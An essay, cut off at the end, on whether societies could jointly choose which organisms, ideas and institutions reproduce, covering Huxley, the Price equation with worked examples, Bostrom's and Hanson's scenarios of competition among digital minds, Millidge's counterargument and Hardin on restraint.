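# Choosing what survives: coordinated control over the reproduction of organisms, ideas and institutions

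## Selection, fitness and what it would mean to choose the criterion

Coordinated control over reproduction means that a society, or many societies acting together, decides which kinds of organism, idea and institution leave copies of themselves. At present, competition decides much of this. Whatever multiplies fastest tends to fill the available space, whether or not anyone values it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known modern version of the proposal in 2004, but its central idea dates from the Victorian era.

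Thomas Henry Huxley, the English biologist and defender of Darwin, sketched that picture in an 1893 lecture and developed it in the "Prolegomena" to *Evolution and Ethics* (Huxley, 1894). He described the downs outside a window in southern England, where grasses, weeds and gorse had competed for the same thin soil since before the Romans came, and beside them a walled garden three or four years old. On the downs, hundreds of seedlings compete for space enough for one, and frost and drought kill the losers. In the garden, the gardener limits multiplication, gives every plant space and food, protects it from frost, and keeps whatever comes nearest to a personal standard of the useful or the beautiful, discarding the rest. Over many generations, this kind of selection turned wild kale into cabbage. Huxley complained that people forget that struggle is only one means of selection, and that a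 garden without any struggle can still change in the direction the gardener likes. But the garden needs constant upkeep. Without the gardener, native weeds would choke the exotic plants, and within a century or two little but foundations would remain.

To consider whether people could control their own selection, Huxley imagined a colony under an administrator as far above humans as humans are above their cattle. The administrator ends the struggle among the colonists and selects them for courage, industry and cooperative intelligence. But peace and plenty let the population grow until the colony is full, and the administrator must then either let the struggle return or weed out the surplus people. Huxley thought no human society could supply such an administrator from its own ranks. It could find someone ruthless enough, but not intelligent enough. Even the keenest judge of character, shown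 a hundred boys and girls under fourteen, could not tell which would make good citizens, and by the time their adult lives showed it, they would already have had children. Huxley also feared that people who had trained themselves to contemplate removing the weak would have little left of the sympathy that holds societies together.

Eugenic programmes later tried some of what Huxley had warned against. The objection about sympathy is much weaker against control of ideas and institutions, since a society can drop a business practice without killing anyone. The objection about intelligence still applies in full, because whoever picks the variants has to know early enough for the choice to matter which ones will turn out well.

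### Genes, memes and organisations

A variant is one version of anything that leaves copies, such as a gene, a type of mind, an idea, a custom or a form of organisation. Selection is the change in a population that happens because some variants leave more copies than others. It can occur without DNA, as long as variants differ, copies resemble their originals, and the differences are linked to the number of copies.

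Genes vary through mutation, parents pass copies to their offspring, and selection works through survival and the number of children. A meme is an idea, practice or norm viewed as something people copy from one another. *Competition between Memes and Genes* (Heylighen, Principia Cybernetica Web, 1994) lists the main differences between the two. Memes can pass between any two people, in hours rather than generations, and one person can pass a meme to an almost unlimited number of others. A harmful meme can also disappear without killing its carrier, because other people can hear about the carrier's troubles and drop it.

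Organisations vary in their rules and routines, new ones copy old ones, and some attract many imitators while others fold. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, a study of online communities, treats each community as the unit of selection and tracks how common a cultural trait is within it. But the members of an organisation also compete with each other. Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, gives a minimal model in which an individual's fitness is (x/y)(1 − y), where x is the individual's competitiveness and y is the average in its group. The factor x/y favours individuals who outcompete their neighbours, and 1 − y lowers fitness in groups whose members spend their resources competing with each other. The two pressures balance when competitiveness equals 1 − r, where r measures how similar the members of a group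 are. Competitiveness settles at 0.75 when r is 0.25, which harms every group, and falls to zero when r is 1. An authority that decides which organisations survive therefore leaves much of the selection inside them unchanged.

A meme's spread need not match the spread of its carriers' genes. The standard example is the small family. Colleran (2016) recounts in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that over the past 200 years, people of very different religions, languages and economies have increasingly limited themselves to around two children or fewer. One explanation is that competition for prestigious positions is stiff, people with few children are better placed to win them, and others then copy prestigious people, including their family size. On this account, the norm gains more adherents through imitation than it loses through its adherents having fewer children. Economic accounts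 propose instead that parents may be concentrating money and schooling on a few children whose descendants will eventually be more numerous. Colleran points out that the additional descendants would have to appear at some point, and that nobody has found them.

Religious celibacy is a more vivid but less certain example. Heylighen suggested that the rule spreads because unmarried priests have more time to preach. A celibate priest has no children, but his family may still gain. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, compared 352 societies and found celibacy mainly in monogamous ones with heritable wealth, especially land, where a son in a monastery leaves more inheritance for his brothers. Among societies with celibacy, male celibacy was more common where the groom's side pays at marriage, and a similar but weaker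 pattern linked nuns to dowry. But comparisons between societies cannot establish that families with monks leave more descendants. An earlier study, *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, had argued that they do. A published reply, *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that one key comparison used women's age at first birth instead of their number of children.

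### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, found a way in the early 1970s to write any such change as a sum of two parts. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the value of some measurable trait, z̄ is its average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
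- w is fitness, the number of copies that a member of a given type leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Δz is the difference between a type's own trait value and the average value among its copies.
- Cov(w,z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when types with more of the trait leave more copies.
- E(wΔz) is the average of w times Δz over the original population, so that changes in the copies of prolific types count for more.

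The derivation takes a few lines. Let q be a type's share of the old generation and q′ the share of the new generation that descends from it, so that q′ = qw/w̄. A descendant counts under its ancestor's type even if it has changed. Writing z′ for the average trait value among a type's descendants, and summing over types,

Δz̄ = Σq′z′ − Σqz = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z).

The sum with (q′ − q) gives the change due to shifting shares, with trait values held fixed. The sum with (z′ − z) gives the change due to shifting trait values, weighted by the new shares. Substituting qw/w̄ for q′ turns the first sum into the covariance term and the second into the expectation term.

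Suppose 100 workshops differ in how many hours of paid rest they give each week. Those that give less rest earn more, and more new workshops copy them. But founders who copy the harshest workshops tend to give slightly more rest than those workshops do. Each generation of workshops replaces the one before.

| Type | Number | Hours of rest (z) | Successors each (w) | Change in copying (Δz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
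| Harsh | 25 | 0 | 3 | +2 |
| Middling | 50 | 10 | 2 | +1 |
| Easy | 25 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Average rest is 10 hours and average fitness is 2. The average of wz is 15, so the covariance is 15 − 20 = −5, and dividing by 2 gives −2.5. The average of wΔz is 2.5, and dividing by 2 gives +1.25. The sum is −1.25, so average rest falls to 8.75 hours. A direct count gives the same average, since 75 new workshops give 2 hours, 100 give 11 and 25 give 20.

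A society that wanted more rest could control either how many copies each workshop leaves or what changes in copying. If every workshop may found exactly two successors, the covariance vanishes, only the softening remains, and the average rises to 11. If competition continues as before but every new workshop must give three hours more rest than its model, selection still takes off 2.5 hours, the rule adds 3, and the average rises only to 10.5. It starts falling again as soon as enforcement stops.

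Whether selection or copying matters more depends on the thing copied. Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that the copying term is usually close to zero for genes, because DNA replication is faithful and mutations are random with respect to function. A breeder therefore works almost entirely by choosing which organisms reproduce. In culture, changes made in copying can outweigh selection. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each newcomer learning from five predecessors. In one version, singers of complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more pupils, so selection favoured complexity throughout. The songs still got simpler, because pupils forgot the surprising passages and replaced them with obvious ones. The same could happen under an academy that gave all its prizes to difficult music. Whether people copy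 ideas faithfully enough for the comparison with genes to hold is disputed.

Critics have called the equation empty. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that somebody learning the game needs to know exactly that. Both have a point. The equation is an identity, true of any population, and it predicts nothing, because it takes this generation's fitnesses as given and contains no information about the next generation's. It is useful for control as bookkeeping, since a scheme has to change w or Δz to have any effect. The exception is newcomers from outside, such as seeds that blow over Huxley's wall, because the derivation assumes that every copy has an ancestor inside the population.

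### If whatever persists is fit

The idea of choosing what survives raises an old puzzle about fitness. The biologist C. H. Waddington described the fittest individuals as those most effective at leaving gametes to the next generation. On that definition, "the fittest survive" comes close to "what leaves most descendants leaves most descendants". Control over reproduction could then never favour the less fit, because whatever it favoured would be fit by virtue of surviving, and a cabbage tended by a gardener would count as fitter than the weeds the gardener pulls up.

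The usual solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains, is to treat fitness as a propensity, a tendency to leave a certain number of offspring in a given environment. An organism can be fit and still die childless through bad luck, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. Philosophers still argue over the exact mathematical definition, but the important point here is that fitness depends on the environment. Huxley used this point in the 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, observing that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, though they would not have become better in any other sense.

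The American philosopher John Dewey (1898) made the same point against Huxley in a reply also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that conditions alone determine what counts as "fit", and that for human beings the conditions include society with all its habits, demands and ideals. The gardener uses one part of the environment to alter another, and so is not fighting nature. Dewey imagined the leader of an early band who refuses to abandon the sick and the old, arguing that caring for them will teach the band foresight and loyalty and so make it stronger in war. The speech is invented and proves nothing about real bands, but it is a fair warning against assuming that whatever people value must be a handicap.

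Coordinated control changes which traits are fit rather than rescuing the unfit. The selection criterion is the property that decides which variants leave more copies, whether or not anyone chose it. A variant's competitive fitness is how fast it would spread if nobody coordinated to help or hinder it. Weeds have higher competitive fitness than cabbages on the open downs, but inside a walled garden the selection criterion is the gardener's taste, which favors the cabbages.

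The workshops behave the same way. Suppose a law bars any workshop with less than 10 hours of rest from founding successors. Harsh workshops now leave no successors, middling ones still leave two each, and the remaining type still leaves one each. Selection alone then raises average rest from 10 hours to 12. Middling workshops are now the fittest, but harsh ones still have the highest competitive fitness and would spread again if the law were repealed.

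Competitive fitness is hard to define precisely because there is no society without coordination in which to observe how a variant would do. Schooling and public opinion, for example, already encourage some conduct and punish other conduct, which Dewey counted as a form of selection quicker than death. In practice, one has to name a particular rule and ask how the variant would fare without it if everything else stayed the same.

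Dewey went further and concluded, mistakenly, that what is fittest under the whole of existing conditions is also the best. Conditions can be bad, and a law that rewarded informers would make informing fit. Once people can change the conditions, they need a reason to prefer one set to another, and fitness under either set does not provide one. Huxley's remark that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does still holds.

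### Owners, truces and markets

Choosing a criterion jointly is different from breeding. A breeder owns the stock, applies a private standard and stands outside the population. People who set rules for their own society are among the variants those rules will favour or hold back, and they have to agree with one another. They can agree without anyone getting exactly what they want. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one that competition drives in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi excludes a compromise that leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied, so long as the dominant actors could have agreed to it beforehand. That condition is easy to meet, because the dominant actors may be few.

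The proposal also does not require an end to competition. Huxley's gardener ends the struggle and keeps selecting, but under the law on rest hours the remaining workshops can compete as freely as before. A population can still change under a truce in which nobody chooses what survives. When every workshop left two successors, average rest still changed by an hour because founders kept altering what they copied.

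People also set up competitions on purpose, as when businesses compete for customers and politicians for votes under rules made for a reason. Assadi does not count the results of these competitions as unchosen, because some actor instituted them for a purpose. Other competitions emerge from uncoordinated actions that serve no purpose, and Assadi's example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but farmland fed more people, larger groups tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. A market that punishes fraud and enforces contracts is a designed competition. Its rules make honest profit a better route to growth than theft, and a legislature can revise them if the wrong businesses win.

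The legislature's own country, however, is usually in a competition that nobody designed. Huxley saw that a colony as a whole must still compete in the struggle for existence outside, to conquer or be conquered, even if its laws completely suppress the struggle among its settlers.

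## What competition would select if left alone

The spread of farming shows how little choice undesigned competition leaves to those caught in it. Assadi recounts that foragers, who were healthier than farmers but outnumbered, could migrate, die or take up farming. Assadi disputes the geographer Jared Diamond's description of agriculture as the worst mistake in the history of the human race, because nobody chose it. A band that foresaw the consequences and kept foraging could still have lost its land, and Stone Age people had no way to agree across a continent that nobody would farm. Some of the foragers who escaped lived where farmers could not reach them, such as the Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean, a few of whom still live much as their ancestors did.

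So competition can leave most people in worse health for thousands of years, even if no one wants it to. Early farming is weaker evidence that competition could do anything more drastic, because early farmers still had friends, children and songs, and their way of life eventually supported the cities and sciences that let most people now live long lives. The fear that competition could remove whatever makes life worth living rests mostly on arguments about minds that do not yet exist.

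### How far to trust the record

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) set out that argument, beginning with the case for optimism. Life started with simple unconscious replicators and went on to produce brains, language and reason. Culture and technology then brought longer lives and higher incomes. From this record, one might conclude that evolution of one kind or another will keep leading somewhere good. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view, after Voltaire's incurable optimist.

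Bostrom's first objection is that much of the progress may have been luck, and that nobody could tell by looking back. Suppose that life dies out on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it begins, before intelligent observers evolve. All observers will then live on the exceptions and see an unbroken history of success. They would see the same history if life almost always succeeded, so that history doesn't favor either hypothesis. He calls this an observation selection effect.

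The objection applies only to steps that were necessary for observers to exist. People were already wondering about their origins in 1700, so the gains in health and income since then were not among those steps, and they do count as evidence. Bostrom has a separate reply to this evidence, which is that a real trend can still end. He does not predict that this one will. He thinks there is no strong reason to believe either that unguided evolution leads somewhere terrible or that it doesn't.

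### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, some people become uploads, which are human minds emulated on computers. Engineers then learn to separate the parts of these minds and connect them to parts of others. An upload can rent arithmetic from a specialist company, later rent its language skills, and finally hand its personal decisions to a module that reads its goals and manages its assets. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so the standard spreads. Uploads who insist on doing everything themselves lose ground to those who don't, and the process may end in a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

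Bostrom compares the inhabitants of that world to corporations and states, which are complex and powerful but which most people value only for what they do for human beings, and close down without remorse when they stop being useful. He would consider it a disaster if machines with no value in themselves replaced humans. Replacement by machines would not otherwise bother him, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

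The scenario requires modules that can be combined easily. If a mathematics module works well only with the language module it was developed with, and both need a particular decision-maker, the most efficient package might be about the size of a human mind. Companies face a similar choice between making parts and buying them, and some still make their own. Bostrom accepts that mind-sized packages could prove most efficient but sees no reason to count on it. Human minds may be the best design for a brain that nobody can copy or take apart, but those limits would no longer apply.

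In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives but nearly everything else people value disappears. People enjoy jokes, sport, friendship, food and philosophy for their own sake because a taste for such things once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In future, the fittest way to live may be ceaseless repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom calls those who keep consciousness and the activities they find worthwhile in themselves "eudaemonic agents", and they are outcompeted in both scenarios.

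### Out of equilibrium

These stories are worth taking seriously because present human life is a poor guide to what selection favours. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Human desires took shape when a desire for sex and an attachment to children were enough to produce descendants, but contraception has since separated sex from reproduction. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. He expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would slowly evolve a direct wish for many children or an instinctive horror of birth control. Culture might raise fertility sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman. But the worldwide move to small families shows that culture can also lower fertility for two centuries.

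People have become rich because the economy has grown faster than the population, and the population has not caught up. Population growth has been slow because people want few children, can have only about one a year, and must wait about fifteen years for each to mature. None of these limits would apply to digital minds, meaning minds that run as software. A copy would be an adult immediately, and the population could double in days. A state that promised every digital mind a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, income per head would fall until most minds could no longer afford another copy.

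Expansion into space would not keep resources ahead of population growth for long. A civilisation that spreads in every direction at the speed of light fills a sphere whose radius is proportional to the time t since it set out, so its total resources grow as t³. Between the hundredth year and the two-hundredth, that total grows eightfold. In the same century, a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Any steady exponential growth, however slow, eventually exceeds any power of t.

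Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, calls the present an "age of spandrels", using the biologists' word for features that arise as by-products. Science, music and fashion mostly do not help some people to outbreed others, but come from inherited tendencies expressed in new surroundings. Assadi adds that technology has lately changed too fast for selection to take full effect. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them economically. A costly policy can survive for decades if the conditions that make it costly keep changing. If technology one day stopped improving, selection would have time to eliminate the least competitive practices.

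Bostrom doubts that poetry and dancing would survive as advertisements of ability. People already had such habits in the Pleistocene, when life was much harder, and one explanation is that only a healthy and capable person can spare the effort to be good at something useless. A peacock's tail works the same way. But much display serves courtship, and uploads would need no mates. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have little use for its poems. Some forms of display are also not worth preserving, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

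Eudaemonic agents could lose the competition in two ways. They might run out of resources and die, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or their numbers might hold steady while their share of the population and of all wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom considers even this milder outcome a disaster, because the other agents would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. He is comparing it with the best that could have happened, and the survivors might be quite content. He also concedes that the eudaemonic agents could grow richer even as their share of wealth falls. For example, property-owning robots with no feelings could leave them better off if the robots produced enough.

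The political scientist Allan Dafoe later called such losses "value erosion". EA Forum's *Value erosion*, quoting Dafoe (2020) in *AI Governance*, defines it as a process in which countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values multiply because they outcompete the rest. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that once one group gains an advantage from a new practice, the others must adopt it or lose their resources to that group. In Assadi's usage, this counts as a catastrophe if the future falls drastically short of what was possible, even if its value does not fall to zero.

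### A race across the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models one case of unrestrained competition mathematically. Colonists send out small craft called seeds. A seed lands at an "oasis" such as a star and uses local materials to grow a colony, which launches seeds of its own. All colonists have the same technology, which has stopped improving. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it, so the first to arrive gets it. Colonists differ in what they want, and daughter colonies resemble their parents. A later chapter, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that taking an occupied oasis is not worth the resources required, and that no central power can reward or punish colonists who are moving away from it at high speed.

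In simplified notation, the number of daughter colonies that a colony can expect at the leading edge is

G = R / (C × A)

- R is the stock of resources that the colony has built up by the time it launches, after subtracting fixed costs.
- C is the cost of one seed, which rises with the seed's speed and toughness.
- A is the number of seeds that the colony must launch for one to survive the trip.

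If x is the distance from one colony to the next and T the time from one landing to the next, the settlers advance at speed x/T. Hanson found that the leading edge moves at the highest x/T for which G is at least 1. Suppose that colonies at the edge averaged two surviving daughters. One of them could launch earlier, or build faster seeds that take more resources, and average only 1.5 daughters. Its descendants would still multiply, and they would pull ahead, leaving the rest behind the edge. This continues until nobody can travel faster without dying out. Each colony then leaves one surviving daughter on average, however many seeds it launches.

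Even small indulgences can leave a lineage far behind in a race to colonize the stars. Suppose one lineage spends 100 years at each star and 20 years crossing ten light-years to the next, while a second spends an extra year at each star on music. After a million years the second lineage is almost 700 light-years behind, and every star it reaches is already taken. The race selects for colonists who grow as fast as they can, take large risks, and ignore what happens to a place after their seeds have left. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash but leaves the thick trunks standing, because colonists in a race have no use for resources that are slow to extract. He adds that people could still find nobility and happiness in such lives, as subsistence farmers have done.

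Most of the settled volume would eventually lie far behind the edge, however. In the 1998 version of the model, the stragglers hurry after the front and leave large quiet regions behind them. In the later chapter, Hanson points out that a colony which has launched its seeds loses almost nothing by leaving a few people behind, so selection against doing so is weak. Those people could fill the abandoned region and hold it indefinitely, since invading it would not be worthwhile. Their way of life would depend on what their ancestors happened to prefer. The model therefore predicts a ruthless front but predicts little about life behind it. Hanson gave the whole set of assumptions at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now.

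In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) questions how much of the available resources a race to settle space would use up. Hanson's seeds make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act on, whereas Sandberg's probes fly straight to distant galaxies and go through few. On his figures, converting one solar system's mass into energy and probes could send some 5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of equipment to each of 10¹⁵ stars in a supercluster, at about 96 percent of the speed of light. Dust and radiation limit a probe's speed, so any fuel beyond what it needs to reach that limit is wasted. Racing at full speed would then use only a very small part of the resources the racers could reach. Hanson had assumed that no seed could reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so the disagreement is largely about engineering. Sandberg still allows that much could be wasted if settlers lose contact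 before agreeing on rules, because early conflicts could use up resources that would be worth far more in the distant future.

### Competition as the source of kindness

In December 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge defended nearly the opposite view in a talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He was answering the essayist Scott Alexander, who had feared that competition among fast-copying AIs would eliminate every value except growth. Millidge looked for evidence in places where competition is already that severe. Plankton live in a nearly uniform ocean, compete for the same light, and multiply until something stops them. Yet there are a great many kinds of plankton, when only one should remain if severe competition produced a single perfect competitor.

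Millidge gives several reasons: returns diminish, an organism that spends energy on one ability has less for another, and each new species creates openings for others that eat it, infest it or live on its waste. Biologists call the result frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. When one type becomes very common, anything that exploits its weaknesses does well, and the common type's advantage shrinks.

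An invented example shows how much protection this can give. Two kinds of plankton live in a bay, and p is the first kind's share of the population. Each member of the first kind leaves 2 − p offspring and each member of the second leaves 1 + p, so each kind does better when it is rare. If the first kind makes up 90 percent of the population, its members leave 1.1 offspring against the others' 1.9, and its share drops to about 84 percent in one generation. The shares eventually settle at half each. Now suppose the first kind wastes energy on a useless habit, so that each member leaves 0.4 fewer offspring. The balance point moves from 0.5 to (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The wasteful kind becomes less common but survives, and it disappears only if the habit reduces each member's offspring by one or more.

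A value that puts its holders at a disadvantage can thus persist if they have a niche of their own. But rarity has to benefit them, as it does plankton species that feed on something different or resist a different parasite. The last conscious accountant gains nothing from being rare when competing with unconscious accountants for the same clients.

Millidge also argues that competition produced human values. Humans and every other species evolved under harsh competition for food and mates. If such competition always removed affection and play, no animals would be affectionate or playful. Groups whose members help each other beat individuals who fight alone, so selection favoured friendship and love. Anger helps a group deal with cheats, and Millidge thinks that even envy helps by keeping any one member from growing too powerful. Curiosity and play lead animals to explore. Honour, justice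 and liberal politics came later, as ways for larger societies to teach and enforce cooperation, and during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries liberal societies outcompeted most others. Millidge doubts that values flourish when competition eases, because random drift away from what works mostly produces oddities that nobody wants.

This is good evidence that competition can produce things people value. But the evidence comes from creatures that could not copy themselves, merge or read each other's minds, and Millidge acknowledges that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions.

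### Would the conditions hold among digital minds?

In the talk, Millidge lists six conditions and then asks how AIs might fail to meet them. The table's last column combines Millidge's suggestions with some inferences from them.

| Condition | Why it matters | Among digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any single member | Doubtful if a few minds pull far ahead |
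| Gains from working together | Partners are worth keeping | Good if goals are varied, poor if each mind pursues one goal that needs all available matter |
| Cheating that others can punish | Honesty and anger have a use | Minds that can inspect each other may rule out cheating altogether |
| Memory and reputation | A betrayal costs future partners | Excellent records, but copying and merging may blur who did what |
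| Good communication | Coalitions can form and bargain | Much better than among humans |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "do not steal" beat calculating each case | Doubtful if calculation is cheap |

Memory and communication favour cooperation, and Millidge thinks AIs might turn out to be far better at it than humans. But easy calculation and perfect monitoring would remove the need for some human values. On Millidge's account, many of these values are rules of thumb for beings who cannot work out when a theft would go unpunished, or who need to guard against liars. An AI that could always work out whether it would be punished would not need a rule against theft, nor would AIs need to value honesty if they could not deceive each other. Such AIs may cooperate more than humans ever have while holding fewer of the values that made humans cooperative.

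Equal power matters, as a standard exercise in game theory shows. Two parties meet repeatedly, and each earns 3 points a round while both cooperate. A party that cheats a trusting partner earns 5 once, but trust then ends for good and each earns 1 a round. If d is the probability that another round follows each one, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperating is at least as good when d is at least one half. But if one party is strong enough to extort 4 points a round after trust ends, that party does better by cheating however likely another round is, because cheating is then worth 5 + 4d/(1 − d), which is more than 3/(1 − d) for every value of d.

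Other weak parties can change this calculation by uniting. Millidge expects most politics among AIs to take place when the strongest AI is more powerful than any other but weaker than the rest combined. A mind stronger than all the others combined would have nothing to fear from a coalition. Millidge also suspects that minds might merge into ever larger ones until only one is left, and competition would then no longer shape its values.

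Readers of the talk replied that cooperation was never at risk. One distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from acting friendly because it is useful. People drop the second kind of behaviour as soon as something else serves them better, just as they would replace an appointment calendar. Another argued that corporations make agreements, guard their reputations and form alliances, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. That world would be Bostrom's first scenario with a flourishing system of trust. Millidge's argument explains why cooperative behaviour would evolve, but leaves open what, if anything, the cooperators would feel.

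A further objection is that competition may not preserve concern for the weak. Humans evolved kindness towards others of similar strength, and their treatment of other species is not encouraging. Tomasik expects reciprocal help among the powerful to persist and even grow, because it makes them more successful. Tomasik is unsure whether concern for those who can offer nothing in return would last, and thinks it will probably fade if living standards fall back to subsistence.

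### From different to destroyed

Fitness and value are different properties, and Assadi reasonably finds it strange to assume that they are perfectly correlated. But an imperfect correlation does not necessarily mean that competition destroys value. In the Price equation, let z be how much of something valuable each type has. Selection lowers the average of z only when the covariance of fitness and z is negative. An imperfect correlation can still be positive, in which case competition raises the average. Because the correlation is imperfect, however, the outcome will probably not be the best one available.

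A positive correlation may not last, though. Imagine equal numbers of four types of digital mind. Two types earn 8 units of computing time per generation and two earn 20. Each mind spends some units on play and makes one copy with each remaining unit. Each generation replaces the last.

| Type | Earned | Spent on play | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, playful | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Poor, dull | 8 | 0 | 8 |
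| Rich, playful | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Rich, dull | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The dull types increase their share from the start, with 28 copies to the playful types' 23 in the first generation. Yet average play first rises from 1.25 units to about 1.4 over two generations, because the most playful minds are also rich and multiply faster than the poor. By then the poor types have mostly gone, and the remaining difference is whether the rich minds play. Average play then falls below 1 by the fifth generation, to about 0.4 by the tenth and about 0.05 by the twentieth. An observer in the second generation would have seen only steady improvement and could have drawn the Panglossian conclusion.

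The decline depends on two assumptions, that play reduces the number of copies a mind makes and brings nothing in return, and that another type of mind earns just as much without playing. If play taught the minds something that raised their earnings, as Millidge says of curiosity, the playful minds could outcompete the others. Whales lost their legs, which had become useless, but they still have lungs and must surface to breathe, presumably because no series of small, useful changes led back to gills. Some of what people value may also have survived because there was no easy alternative. Such traits would be less protected in digital minds, since an engineer can replace a part outright.

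So much depends on how closely the things people value are tied to power, and for most of them nobody knows. The extreme case is a world dominated by locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Its inhabitants would probably be complex, because they would have to build starships, solve unfamiliar problems and outwit rivals trying to do the same. A mindless replicator might still sometimes win, as viruses sometimes kill much cleverer organisms. No current theory of consciousness settles whether the inhabitants would be conscious. That world would be full of consciousness if it comes with any mind that models itself and its surroundings well enough, but if it is a peculiarity of how brains do the job, a more efficient design could do without it.

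Beauty and cooperation are easier to judge. Efficient things can be beautiful, like racing yachts, or ugly, like battery farms, so any beauty would be accidental. Cooperation would exist among those strong enough to be useful allies. Frequency-dependent selection could also keep many ways of life going at once, so the world might look more like a rainforest than a mass of identical machines, but its inhabitants might still suffer. Tomasik traces pain to learning, since animals that suffered from an injury learned to avoid the next one, and minds under pressure to learn quickly might suffer a great deal. In that case the world could be worse than an empty one. Removing competition would not guarantee an end to suffering, because a peaceful civilisation might still run minds that learn through pain, or simulate the whole history of wild animals. Tomasik nevertheless expects a future without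 Darwinian competition to be better.

The historical evidence is too limited to decide between these pictures. Competition among farming societies made lives worse without emptying them of feeling, and competition in human evolution produced love and curiosity in animals that needed both. Neither case shows what happens when a competitor can delete a feeling and keep the associated skill. Bostrom's refusal to predict therefore seems wiser than confidence on either side. Still, the possibility that competition would eliminate feeling is serious enough to ask whether those who want more from life than growth could keep up by expanding just as fast and postponing everything else.

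## Why restraint by some is not enough, and when it might be

The idea of expanding at full speed and postponing everything else is a reply to an old argument against restraint. People who limit their own growth leave fewer successors than people who don't. If successors resemble their predecessors, the willingness to hold back becomes rarer with each generation, until hardly anyone has it.

### Birth control and conscience

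Charles Galton Darwin, a theoretical physicist and grandson of the naturalist, applied this argument to birth control in his book *The Next Million Years* (1952). Time's review, *Million-Year Prophecy*, called his method "social physics". Darwin treated people much as a physicist treats gas molecules, whose average behaviour is predictable even when no single molecule's is. He expected people to multiply until food ran short, whatever governments and churches did. The one hope he saw, according to Time, was that after about a million years humans might give way to a new species that could control its numbers.

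In *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, Darwin (1953) defended the book against a critic who trusted voluntary family planning to regulate the population. He predicted, as Bostrom later did, that people would slowly evolve a direct wish for children. He argued that some people already have this wish and will tend to have the most children, so their share of the population will grow, painlessly and almost unnoticed, over thousands of years. Darwin feared that the new instinct would overshoot, as he thought the sexual instinct had, and destroy any prospect of general prosperity. He thought religion could act faster. Seven years before a contraceptive pill went on sale, he assumed that a cheap one would come and predicted that its most conspicuous effect would be to strengthen any creed that forbade it, because the faithful would have the largest families and most children adopt their parents'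 creed. He acknowledged that his argument would fail if contraception turned out not to make families smaller, because selection would then have nothing to correct.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin, citing Charles Galton Darwin, argued against relying on appeals to conscience because they select against conscience. When a society asks people to have fewer children, those who respond least produce more of the next generation. This holds whether children get their parents' attitude from genes or from upbringing. Hardin instead proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

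Hardin extended the conclusion to every shared resource, but it needs a qualification there. A fisher who spares young fish earns less this year but does not have fewer children as a result. Whether the habit dies out depends on whether other fishers copy the richest fisher or the most respected neighbour. Restraint is self-eliminating only if practising it reduces the number of people who practise it later.

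### How fast restraint could disappear

A small model shows how quickly this could happen. Restrained agents increase by 2 percent a year and unrestrained agents by 3 percent, and at the start there are 99 restrained agents for every unrestrained one. After t years, the ratio of unrestrained agents (U) to restrained agents (R) is

U/R = (1/99) × e^(0.03t) / e^(0.02t) = e^(0.01t) / 99

The numbers are equal when e^(0.01t) = 99, so t = ln 99 / 0.01, or about 460 years.

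| Years | Unrestrained share |
|---|---|
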